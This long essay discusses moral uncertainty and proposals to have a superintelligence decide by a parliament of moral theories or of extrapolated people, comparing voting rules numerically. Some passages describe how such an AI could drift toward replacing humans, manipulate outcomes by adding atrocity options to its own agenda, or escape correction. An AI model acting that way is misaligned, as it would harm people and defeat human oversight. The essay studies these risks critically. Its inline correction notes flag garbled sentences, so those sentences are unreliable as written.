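# Moral parliaments as the decision rule of a superintelligence

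## Moral uncertainty and the idea of a parliament of theories

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is true. The decision-maker imagines an assembly in which every theory she finds at all plausible has delegates, with more delegates for the theories she thinks likelier. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, his colleague at Oxford. Their examples concern a person spending her income or ordering a meal. A superintelligence, an AI system whose intellectual abilities far exceed those of the best human minds in nearly every field, could use the same procedure to decide how to act. Its behavior would depend on details of the procedure that also matter in the simpler examples.

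### Not knowing which theory is true

Alice could spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use this example in *Moral Uncertainty* to distinguish moral uncertainty from uncertainty about facts. Alice could know every relevant fact about the restaurant and the nets and still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. They argue that most of us should be morally uncertain too, partly because ethics is hard and careful people disagree about it, and partly because people are generally overconfident. In psychological studies, people who claim to be 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time.

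A credence is the probability that someone assigns to a moral theory. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves describes a person with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong.

Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, measured on that theory's own scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate it with Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Anne would survive at a welfare level of 50 if she got the whole vial, Charlotte would survive at 100 if she got it, and both would survive at 49 if Susan split it. Susan is sure that welfare adds up, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. On the first view, the choiceworthiness of treating Anne, splitting the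 drug and treating Charlotte is 50, 49 and 0. On the second, it is 50, 98 and 100.

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, yet it seems clear that Susan should do it. Some philosophers, known as externalists, disagree. They hold that what Susan ought to do depends on the true moral theory and her beliefs about ordinary facts, not on her doubts about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists three defenders of this position. Brian Weatherson argues that acting on one's moral credences requires a fetishistic motive, a concern for rightness as such in place of concern for the things that matter. Elizabeth Harman objects that the opposing view would make moral ignorance an excuse, which she thinks it is not. Brian Hedden argues that any rule for acting on moral credences has to compare stakes across theories, which he thinks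 is impossible.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that Susan can be certain that splitting is wrong, conclude that she ought to split, and see no reason to revise her credence in either theory. So "ought" must have two senses, one for what the true theory requires and another for what a conscientious person should do given her doubts. They read the second either as a higher-level moral "ought" or as a requirement of rationality. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) likewise treats the matter as one of rational choice. MacAskill and colleagues answer Weatherson that a decent agent cares about rightness and also about suffering and broken promises for their own sake. They answer Harman that Susan, unlike a fanatic who never tried to find out, has an excuse because she did her best. Greaves objects that externalism gives too little guidance to someone who has to act. I don't think these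 replies settle what kind of "ought" is in play, but they do establish that there is a question worth answering.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "These replies do not settle what kind of 'ought' is in play, but they do establish that there is a question worth answering."*

### Three rules and one dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021) compare the main answers on a single case in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of humans. Vertebrate Welfare also counts the welfare of pigs and many other animals but treats the welfare of clams as negligible. Animal Welfare counts the welfare of all animals. Each of these three views permits only the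 dish that maximises the welfare it counts. The fourth view, No Pork, absolutely prohibits eating pork.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Total credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | 50% |
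| Lentil curry | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the single theory in which she has the highest credence. She orders the pork pie, though she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues for the rule because it gives consistent choices over time and needs no comparison between theories. Its main weakness is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, then notices that her utilitarianism has ten equally plausible variants. Each variant now has 9%, so egoism is her favourite theory, and she may have to do something she is 90% sure is impermissible. Gustafsson later gave up the rule in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, because it can prescribe a series of choices with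 worse expected moral value than the opposite choices on every theory the agent takes seriously.

My Favourite Option removes the counting problem. Kira picks the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. Ten variants of utilitarianism that agree about a choice now together carry the same 90% as a single version would. But the rule ignores how serious each wrong would be. On Human Welfare, the choice of dish makes only a slight difference to pleasure, whereas on the animal-welfare views it involves the slaughter of creatures that matter morally. My Favourite Option treats both simply as wrongdoing. In Susan's case, splitting the drug has no chance of being permissible, so the rule excludes the only option that avoids a grave wrong.

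To maximise expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. For Susan the totals are 50 for treating Anne, 73.5 for splitting the drug and 50 for treating Charlotte, so she splits it. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the counterpart of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain. They imagine someone who does not know whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense, and who cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or what personhood requires. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

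Newberry and Ord think the rule would plausibly lead Kira to the curry, even though it is the dish least likely to be permissible. The case gives no numbers, but suppose each step down her list of dishes reduces Kira's welfare by the same amount, *g*, and the linguine harms the clams by *c*. The three welfare theories, which together have 80% of her credence, all count *g* in favour of the linguine over the curry. Only Animal Welfare, with 10%, counts *c* against the linguine, and No Pork is indifferent. The curry therefore beats the linguine when 0.1*c* is greater than 0.8*g*, that is, when the harm to the clams is more than eight times Kira's loss of enjoyment. That is plausible if clams suffer, but it is an assumption.

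The calculation was easy because three of the theories measure welfare in what looks like the same unit. Often theories share no such unit. An intertheoretic comparison states how much a unit of choiceworthiness on one theory is worth on another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that requires one. Someone can kill one person to save five, and she divides her credence evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she must know whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than breaking the prohibition is according to the other theory. It is unclear what could make either answer true. Some philosophers look for values that the theories share, others posit one universal scale, and others rescale the theories to give each equal influence. None of these methods is generally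 accepted.

The second difficulty is fanaticism, in which a very improbable theory controls a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a man who can save lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth +9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so he must not lie. But he should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which failing to save those lives is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation has no defined answer. Their main reply is that small chances of infinite value cause the same trouble when only the facts are in doubt, so the problem is not special to morality. This is a fair defence of the analogy with expected utility theory, but it does not settle whether the man should lie.

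### Bostrom's parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post of 1 January that year, started from two difficulties: many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility, and even theories of similar form can be hard to combine. Suppose an act adds five units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by two. If someone divides her credence between maximising the total and maximising the average, it is not obvious what she should do. Bostrom and Ord had arguments against several proposed solutions, tricks for a few special cases, and the idea of a parliament.

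Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result. They behave as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, a method that Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins. Since the delegates expect a lottery, a bloc with 51% of the seats cannot ignore everyone else. The decision-maker never has to act on an unlucky draw, because no lottery takes place.

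Bostrom imagines a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly serve her own satisfaction, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues to win on the few they care about most. She might donate part of her income to research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly. Under My Favourite Theory she would donate nothing on moral grounds. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, utilitarian concern for vast numbers of future people might determine everything she does.

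The model is attractive because a theory's power comes from its number of delegates, who can't gain more by declaring every issue momentous. The theories also don't need a common scale, since each delegate only has to know what matters more or less on her own theory. This gives the model an answer to Hedden, who assumed in his argument against credence-sensitive rules that they all require intertheoretic comparisons.

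Bostrom nevertheless called the model "a kind of metaphor". He and Ord did not believe it was literally and exactly correct, and they thought it was somewhat under-determined, but it seemed to them to get things roughly right. The 2009 description leaves large gaps, since it does not specify how the delegates bargain or what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves criticizes this omission and fills it with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from economics. Newberry and Ord, who first presented the idea formally twelve years after the blog post, propose a voting method but still describe the moral parliament as a family of possible solutions. They concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

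Kira's dinner shows how much is still open. Her parliament has 100 members: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Newberry and Ord reason from the strength of the delegates' objections. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pork pie, and the ten from Animal Welfare oppose the linguine about as firmly. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, though many would prefer another dish. Since the delegates expect a lottery to decide the vote, those who strongly oppose a dish have reason to talk others out of voting for it, and the curry is the most plausible compromise.

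I am less sure than they are.

The Animal Welfare delegates have a reason to negotiate, but it is harder to see what they could offer. Of the hundred delegates, the seventy from Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare prefer the linguine to the curry, ten prefer the curry, and twenty are indifferent. The Human Welfare delegates rank the curry last and would expect to keep a 40% chance of the pie by holding out for it. With only one dinner on the agenda, nobody can compensate them for giving up that chance. If the parliament settled many meals together, the Animal Welfare delegates could concede something on another meal in return for sparing the clams. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the case has too little structure for a formal verdict. It seems the parliament would choose the curry only if it had a longer agenda or if some delegates made sacrifices without getting anything in return.

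### A procedure or a standard

One can propose a rule for moral uncertainty as a criterion of rightness or as a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness determines which option is right, whether or not anyone could work it out. A decision procedure is a method an agent uses to choose. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in 1971 in a discussion of utilitarianism. The two can differ, since a person might do more good by following a few simple rules than by trying to calculate the good every time.

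Newberry and Ord defend the parliament partly as a decision procedure. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a person has to estimate how strongly each theory favours each option, convert the estimates to a common scale and take an average. Even if expected choiceworthiness is the better criterion, she may find it easier to imagine what a set of advocates would agree on, and her choices may come closer to the ideal that way. This argument relies on people's difficulty with these estimates, which a superintelligence might not share. If it doesn't, the parliament would need some other justification as its decision procedure.

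*Correction: the sentence "I am less sure than they are", in the discussion of Kira's parliament, should be deleted.*

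## What it would mean for a superintelligence to decide by moral parliament

Some people proposed putting a moral parliament inside an AI because they feared what a very powerful system would do if it pursued one set of values without restraint. Others wanted a fair way to decide whose values the AI should serve. The first aim calls for delegates who represent moral theories, while the second calls for delegates who represent people.

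### The automated moral parliament

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists an automated moral parliament among its research goals for reducing existential risk from AI and describes it in one paragraph of an appendix. Sub-agents, the component programs of a larger AI system, would submit their decisions to an internal parliament. The parliament would draw on the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders and inform the system's choice of actions.

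Proponents give four reasons for building a moral parliament. First, a system that consults a single moral theory may leave out something important. Second, a parliament should be harder to game. Proponents expect future AIs to pursue scores that other AIs assign as a stand-in for human values, and a strong optimiser will look for actions that score well but are bad. An action that fools one delegate might not fool the rest. Third, a delegate who is unsure could ask a human for help. Fourth, the parliament could restrain a rogue agent faster than a person could.

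The point about gaming holds only if the delegates make different mistakes. If one model simulates all of them, a misleading description of the situation could deceive them all at once. The point about speed is sound, but it applies equally to any fast automated overseer.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the idea more fully and gives the parliament more power, since the AI follows the vote. He worries that an AI with one objective would pursue it at the expense of everything else people value, or would make today's moral mistakes permanent. In his example, people give utilitarianism a 40% chance of being correct, Kantianism 30% and virtue ethics 30%, and the AI simulates delegates in those proportions. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with digital minds that use resources more efficiently. The Kantian delegates would never allow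 this, but they do not care about improving anyone's life. (Many Kantians would object to this portrait, since Kant thought people have a duty to help others.) The two groups compromise by agreeing that humans will survive and the AI will maximise their wellbeing.

Hendrycks thinks humans would fare much better under this deal than under either group alone. That is right, but the utilitarians might not accept it. Suppose the delegates expect a lottery if the talks fail, as in Bostrom's version, with a 40% chance that the utilitarians win and replace humans. If replacement is worth 1 on the utilitarians' theory and losing is worth 0, they should accept the deal only if maximised human wellbeing is worth more than 0.4. But they wanted to replace humans because digital minds would produce much more wellbeing. If replacement is ten times as good as the deal, the deal is worth 0.1 and they should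 refuse it. They might accept a different bargain, such as one that reserves the Earth for humans and leaves distant galaxies to digital minds. Hendrycks claims only that a parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely, and the example doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Parliaments of extrapolated people

A second group of proposals grew out of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It proposed that a "Friendly" superintelligence should, roughly, do what living humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act only where most of these improved people would want the same thing. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would want under such conditions. For example, if she reaches for a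 glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, the AI should give her water.

Even one person's values can be hard to extrapolate. In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel objected to theories that define a person's good as whatever a fully informed, perfectly rational version of her would advise. A person's outlook changes over her life, so there are many such advisers, and they may disagree. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, written for the online forum LessWrong, proposes a parliament in response. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths of development. It appoints some of them as delegates, who vote and make trades.

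The same device avoids another of Sobel's problems. He argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may prejudice her about the next. A single adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, with her memory wiped in between, and then recover all the memories at once. She might then be unable to judge the lives fairly, or have gone mad. In a parliament, each delegate has to remember only her own life. But no delegate can compare her life with all the others, so she may misjudge what she has missed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* concedes that this might rule out using the parliament to define what is good for someone. It proposes the parliament only as a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what that person values.

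Delegates chosen at random might still be mostly insane if most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane. Delegates simulated in detail might also have moral claims of their own. Sobel also feared that an ideal adviser would find ordinary life so poor that she would recommend death, and a parliament would not prevent this if most of its delegates agreed.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, extends the parliament to everyone alive, with the AI extrapolating each person's volition and giving them all equal weight. The entry uses Bostrom's model to explain why this need not amount to majority rule. A minority of vegans could concentrate their influence on protecting animals, and would probably succeed if few other people gained much from hurting animals. In *A problem with the most recently published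 version of CEV*, Cederborg traces this use of the parliament to the 2016 Arbital entry. In the version he examines, delegates for billions of people vote just once, on which successor AI to build.

Arbital also considers a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would endorse a world where they could own and hurt artificial people, and would gain so much from it that no minority could buy them off. It suggests letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors accept or reject the result. If it rejects the result, the AI runs the procedure again without the parts of humanity that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they held unchecked power. If it rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down. This would stop some disasters, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which undermines the claim that everyone counts equally. Even without a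 majority, a few hostile delegates may win concessions by threatening to vote for something horrible. For a first attempt at advanced AI, Arbital favours a system built for limited tasks over one that uses extrapolated volition.

| Proposal | Who has delegates | How it divides the seats | What the outcome controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Stakeholders' ethical beliefs | Not specified | Advice on which actions to take |
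| Hendrycks | Moral theories, which he also describes as stakeholders' values | By how likely people think each theory is | The AI's actions |
| *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* | Extrapolated versions of one person | Not specified | An estimate of what that person values |
| Arbital | All living humans, extrapolated | Equally | What a superintelligence does for humanity |

### Seats for theories and seats for people

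Hendrycks moves between two designs without separating them. He introduces the parliament as a simulated group of stakeholders with different values, but then gives each theory delegates according to its probability. Giving seats to theories is a way to handle uncertainty about what is right, while giving seats to people is a way to handle disagreement among those who have to live with the decision.

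Suppose 70 out of 100 people accept a theory on which animal suffering does not matter, but the AI has studied the arguments and has only 20% credence in it. The theory would get 20 of the 100 seats in a parliament of theories, while its supporters would get 70 in a parliament of people. If a philosopher discovers a serious flaw in the theory, it should lose delegates at once, but its supporters keep their seats whether or not they change their minds. If the supporters have more children than everyone else, their share of a parliament of people grows, even though the theory is no more likely to be true. People also have wishes unrelated to morality, such as which pizza toppings they like. These matter in a parliament of theories only if some theory gives them weight.

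The two designs need different justifications, and a distinction in Robinson's *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023) helps to show why. Robinson asks how an all-purpose AI should decide when the people it affects disagree about morality. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, the AI should treat their opinions as evidence. If one wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel, there is no truth to discover, and the AI should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement is harder to classify. For example, Emma thinks she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. They may want the holiday equally, and both may want to take it only if it is permissible.

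An epistemic solution treats Emma and Fred's disagreement as evidence about the moral truth. A compromise solution is meant to reach an outcome that is fair or acceptable to both. A moral solution applies a principle, such as a theory of human rights, largely regardless of what they think. Robinson counts rules for moral uncertainty as epistemic solutions, and counts methods of combining people's judgements, such as voting, as compromises. On that classification, a parliament of theories is an epistemic solution and a parliament of people is a compromise.

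A defender of a parliament of theories must therefore show that its credences follow the evidence, and a headcount may be poor evidence. Robinson points out that a popular vote on physics would produce an inaccurate folk physics, and a vote on ethics might do no better. A defender of a parliament of people must show instead that each person is entitled to a say, even if many are mistaken. A mixed parliament needs both arguments and can count the same opinion twice. If a theory's popularity has already raised its credence, its supporters should not get more seats for believing it.

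People often prefer compromise because they expect the public to accept the result, but Robinson replies that an epistemic solution could be equally acceptable if it gave everyone's opinion equal weight. She finds that safety doesn't clearly favour either approach. An AI that followed total utilitarianism might maximise the world's population, but one that combined many people's views, as votes or as evidence, would presumably find that plan unpopular. She also examines the argument that an AI should presuppose nothing the parties dispute. This would favour compromise, because epistemic solutions presuppose that there are moral facts, which many people doubt. But people also dispute how to settle moral disagreements, so the principle would make it hard to justify any method.

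A compromise also rests on moral judgements, including about whose wishes should count. One commenter on the Arbital entry imagines people who disagree about this. One wants equal weight for every living human, another wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, a third wants to include all the humans who have ever lived, and a rich woman wants weight in proportion to present influence. Arbital replies that the people now alive form a simple and obvious group, and that they can choose to take account of animals or the dead. This practical answer may help people cooperate, but it does not show that the excluded have no claim to a seat.

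### What changes at the scale of a superintelligence

When Kira imagines her parliament at dinner, she uses her own credences, but an AI has to get them from somewhere. Hendrycks has the seats depend on how likely "we" think each theory is, and "we" could mean the developers, the public or moral philosophers. The AI might also form its own view. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, and the arguments they study might change an AI's own view a great deal. According to an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection produced some of our values regardless of whether they are true, so we have no good reason to trust them. Some philosophers use such arguments against egoism, and others use them against retribution or against moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences.

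If an argument of this kind persuaded Hendrycks's AI to give up Kantianism entirely, and the AI redistributed the Kantian seats in proportion to its other credences, the utilitarians' share would rise from 40% to 57%, because they held 40 of the 70 remaining seats. They would then have a majority without anyone changing the voting rule or making a threat, and the delegates who most firmly opposed replacing humans would be gone.

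Developers could prevent this by fixing the seats in advance, but that would make present opinion permanent, which Hendrycks hoped to avoid. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues instead that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, but only once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Anyone allowed to change the credences may also be able to change the parliament itself, and a majority might use that power to build a successor in which the minority has no seats.

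Kira also chose from a menu that someone else had written. A superintelligence would have to think of its own options and decide which of its countless actions the parliament should debate. The part of the system that does this would have great influence even without a vote. If it never proposes a future that both humans and digital minds could accept, the delegates could choose one only if they can add options themselves. Hendrycks and his co-author do not say in their proposals who prepares the agenda.

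A superintelligence could also carry out options on which moral theories disagree more than they do about today's options. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares a theory of wellbeing that values pleasure with one that values getting what one wants. Today both favour curing disease and reducing poverty. With much more advanced technology, the first might recommend a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have few meaningful preferences, which would have little value under the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt that most powerful people will agree on the right values and act on them, even with superintelligent advice. If only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, they think we are most likely to reach one through partial agreement combined with trade or compromise, under the right conditions. Their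 argument supports bargaining between people with different values, but it does not show that an AI should contain a parliament of moral theories.

A mistake would also be far more serious. If Kira regrets the curry, she can order something else tomorrow. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people might be unable to recover after losing control of a powerful AI. It would help if someone could inspect the parliament's decision before the AI acted on it, but Arbital describes a drawback. Ancient Greeks who built such a system might have overruled its plan because it included no glorious deaths in battle. Without looking at the plan, though, they might have missed a programming error that destroyed them. Arbital suggests a compromise in which one person sees the result and can only approve or stop it. This limits what the inspector can impose, though she could still reject a good future because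 it shocked her.

Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its AI model Claude should behave. One commenter on Cederborg's post calls it essentially a long list of special cases, many of which contradict one another, and doubts that this approach would work for a superintelligence, because the contradictions would become untenable. A parliament would not automatically do better, since its delegates would also have to reconcile conflicting demands.

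### The argument for the rule, and the seats of false theories

The case for having a superintelligence decide by moral parliament begins with the claim that the superintelligence will face important choices on which plausible moral theories disagree. This is hard to deny. Examples include Hendrycks's question about digital minds and the choice between producing bliss and satisfying preferences.

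The next premise is that no one, including the AI, will know which moral theory is true when the AI starts to act. Its developers certainly won't. A superintelligence might make faster progress in ethics than humans have, but the developers would need some way to tell whether it had discovered the truth or only become confident. Until they can, letting it act on a single theory would be reckless. Robinson similarly says that choosing one theory for an AI is the least safe option, because every moral theory seems to be badly wrong about some cases.

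The argument also assumes that an agent who is uncertain between theories should give weight to more than one of them. The case of Susan's drug is a good reason to accept this, but it supports hedging in general, and an AI could hedge by maximising expected choiceworthiness. So the argument needs the further premise that a parliament hedges better than the alternatives. In its favour, a parliament resists fanaticism and does not need a common scale for comparing theories. But Hendrycks does not specify a voting rule and, like Bostrom, leaves open what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Finally, the argument assumes that developers could make an AI follow the procedure reliably, which is a technical claim that the moral argument does not support.

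An obvious objection is that the rule gives power to false theories, and that a superintelligence has no reason to bargain with their delegates. Utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics contradict one another in their standard forms, so at most one of them is true. At least 60% of the seats in Hendrycks's parliament therefore go to false theories.

The reply is that the superintelligence doesn't know which seats those are. If it followed utilitarianism alone, the credences in the example imply a 60% chance that it would be following a false theory, with no other delegates to object. In a parliament, the true theory has at least some delegates, if someone has thought of it. For a parliament of people, the reply is different, because a person can be entitled to a say in her future even if her moral views are mistaken. That reply is weaker when the decision mainly affects beings who have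 no seats, such as the artificial slaves in Arbital's example.

The AI's uncertainty can justify giving seats to false theories, but only while it lasts. As the AI learns more, theories that fail should lose their delegates, and an AI that came to know the moral truth would have a parliament of one party. That is a good result if the AI is right, but an AI that became confident in a monstrous theory would also have no delegates left to oppose it. To guard against that error, developers would have to reserve seats for theories the AI considers false. Since the AI's own uncertainty would no longer justify those seats, developers would have to appeal to their own doubts about its judgement, or to fairness towards the people who still hold those views.

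## How the voting rule changes the decision

Hendrycks's simulated parliament has delegates but no voting rule. The choice of rule can change the outcome even if the credences and moral opinions stay the same. Suppose an AI has three options and divides its credence among three theories, which score the options from 0 to 100.

| | Theory 1 (45 seats) | Theory 2 (35 seats) | Theory 3 (20 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
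| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Option C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

### Six rules, one parliament

The results below assume that all the delegates vote sincerely and make no deals.

| Voting rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each delegate votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. | A wins with 45 votes, against 35 for C and 20 for B. |
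| Instant run-off | Delegates rank the options. If none has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest drops out and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. | B drops out, Theory 3's votes pass to C, and C beats A by 55 to 45. |
| Borda | Delegates rank the options. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. | B wins with 120 points, against 90 each for A and C. |
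| Approval | Each delegate approves every option she finds good enough, here any option that scores at least 50. | B wins with 100 approvals, against 55 for C and 45 for A. |
| Range | Each delegate scores every option, and the highest total wins. | B wins with an average of 71.5, against 45 each for A and C. |
| Proportional chances | Each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. | A has a 45% chance, C 35% and B 20%. |

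Plurality elects A, even though 55 delegates rank it last. A would lose a head-to-head vote against either B or C by 55 to 45, which makes it a Condorcet loser. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to rules for moral uncertainty from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists the possibility of electing a Condorcet loser as one of plurality's serious flaws. B is the Condorcet winner, since it would beat A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35. Instant run-off still eliminates B first, because only 20 delegates have it as their top choice.

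The result of approval voting depends heavily on the threshold. If delegates approved only options they scored at least 75, each would approve just her favourite, and A would win again.

### When new evidence backfires

An agent that keeps learning will keep changing how many seats each theory holds. MacAskill and colleagues therefore require that greater confidence in a theory never make the outcome worse by that theory's own standards, a condition they call Updating Consistency.

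Instant run-off fails the test. If the same three theories have 25, 40 and 35 seats, A drops out, Theory 1's votes pass to B, and B beats C by 60 to 40. Now suppose the AI finds evidence for Theory 1 and raises its credence in that theory from 25% to 45%, which leaves the others with about 29 and 26 seats. This time B drops out, Theory 3's votes pass to C, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The evidence for Theory 1 has changed the AI's choice from B to C, which Theory 1 scores at 0.

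Some voting methods always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. They need a further rule for cases without one, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Simpson–Kramer method, for example, chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. MacAskill and colleagues test it on a case in which a military commander has four plans for getting aid to a distant town and gives some credence to five moral views. When her credence in one of these views rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the method switches from that view's second-ranked plan to its third-ranked plan. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every method that always elects an existing Condorcet winner can fail in this way, choosing an option that a view ranks lower after credence in that view rises.

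Under the Borda rule, if B is ahead of C and a theory that prefers B gains delegates, B stays ahead because the new ballots give it more points than C. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the rule for theories that only rank options. They think Kant's ethics may be such a theory, since it ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help, but doesn't specify how much worse.

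The Borda count uses only each theory's ranking of the options, so it ignores how much better one option is than another, even when a theory specifies this. Suppose one theory scores three options 10, 9 and 0, and an equally likely theory scores them 0, 90 and 100. The second option is nearly the best on both theories, yet all three tie under the Borda count.

### Scores, stakes and scales

Newberry and Ord restate older answers to moral uncertainty as voting rules. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. In the example, that party represents Theory 1, so A wins, as it does under plurality. The two rules can differ when different theories rank the same option first. If Theory 3's delegates ranked C first, C would win under plurality with 55 votes, while My Favourite Theory would still select A. My Favourite Option corresponds to approval voting in which delegates approve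 whatever their theory permits.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness corresponds to range voting in which delegates don't vote tactically or make deals. B's average score of 71.5 is its expected choiceworthiness, provided that a point represents the same amount of choiceworthiness on every theory.

The proviso matters because rescaling one theory's scores can change the winner under range voting. Multiplying Theory 2's scores by ten raises its score for C to 1,000 and its score for B to 700. Theory 2 still has 35 seats and ranks the options as before, but C now averages 360 and B only 292, so C wins. Any multiplier above about 3.5 has the same effect. Plurality, instant run-off and Borda give the same results as before because they use only votes or rankings.

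If the theories share a unit, the larger numbers mean that ten times as much is at stake according to Theory 2, and a rule that is sensitive to stakes should take this into account. If they share no unit, the change is like measuring a table in decimetres instead of metres and should make no difference.

One remedy is to give every theory the same range, with its worst option at 0 and its best at 100. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended a version of this as a fair way to weigh competing theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that it favours theories that sort options into two extremes. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that sets upper and lower limits on value, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which every wrong act is about equally bad. If each theory's range covers all possible options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion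 people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. The rule then forbids Sophie to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. If a theory's scores have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* (the square root of the variance), each score *x* becomes (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. Theory 2's original scores of 0, 70 and 100 have a mean of 56.7 and a standard deviation of 41.9, so they become −1.35, 0.32 and 1.03. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, which leaves the normalised scores unchanged. Weighted by seats, the totals are 0.43 for B, −0.21 for A and −0.22 for C, so B wins on either scale.

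Equalising variance is meant to give equally likely theories equal say. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the decision, so MacAskill and colleagues measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being all the same. If the scores are plotted as coordinates, this distance is proportional to their standard deviation. They also ask how much a tiny increase in credence in a theory would improve the expected outcome by that theory's own standards, starting from complete uncertainty about the other credences. Equalising variance is the only method that makes this improvement the same for every theory. These are good arguments for the method if equal say is the right goal, but they do not show that theories have equal amounts at stake.

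The method also needs a list of options. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour using only the options available in the decision at hand, because nobody could say how an option compares with everything conceivable. The result then depends on which options are available. For example, an option D that Theory 1 scores at −10,000, Theory 2 at 70 and Theory 3 at 0 has no prospect of winning, but adding it stretches Theory 1's scale so much that B's lead over C under that theory almost disappears after normalisation. C then beats B, by 0.70 to 0.66. An AI that draws up its own list could therefore change its decision by adding an atrocity that it would never commit. Splitting one option into two near-copies can also change the result, so MacAskill and colleagues propose weighting each option by its share of the space of possibilities.

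### Ignoring the extremes

Normalising scores prevents a theory from gaining influence through an arbitrary choice of unit. If theories really share a scale and an improbable one implies enormous stakes, a different remedy is needed. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving out the most extreme scores.

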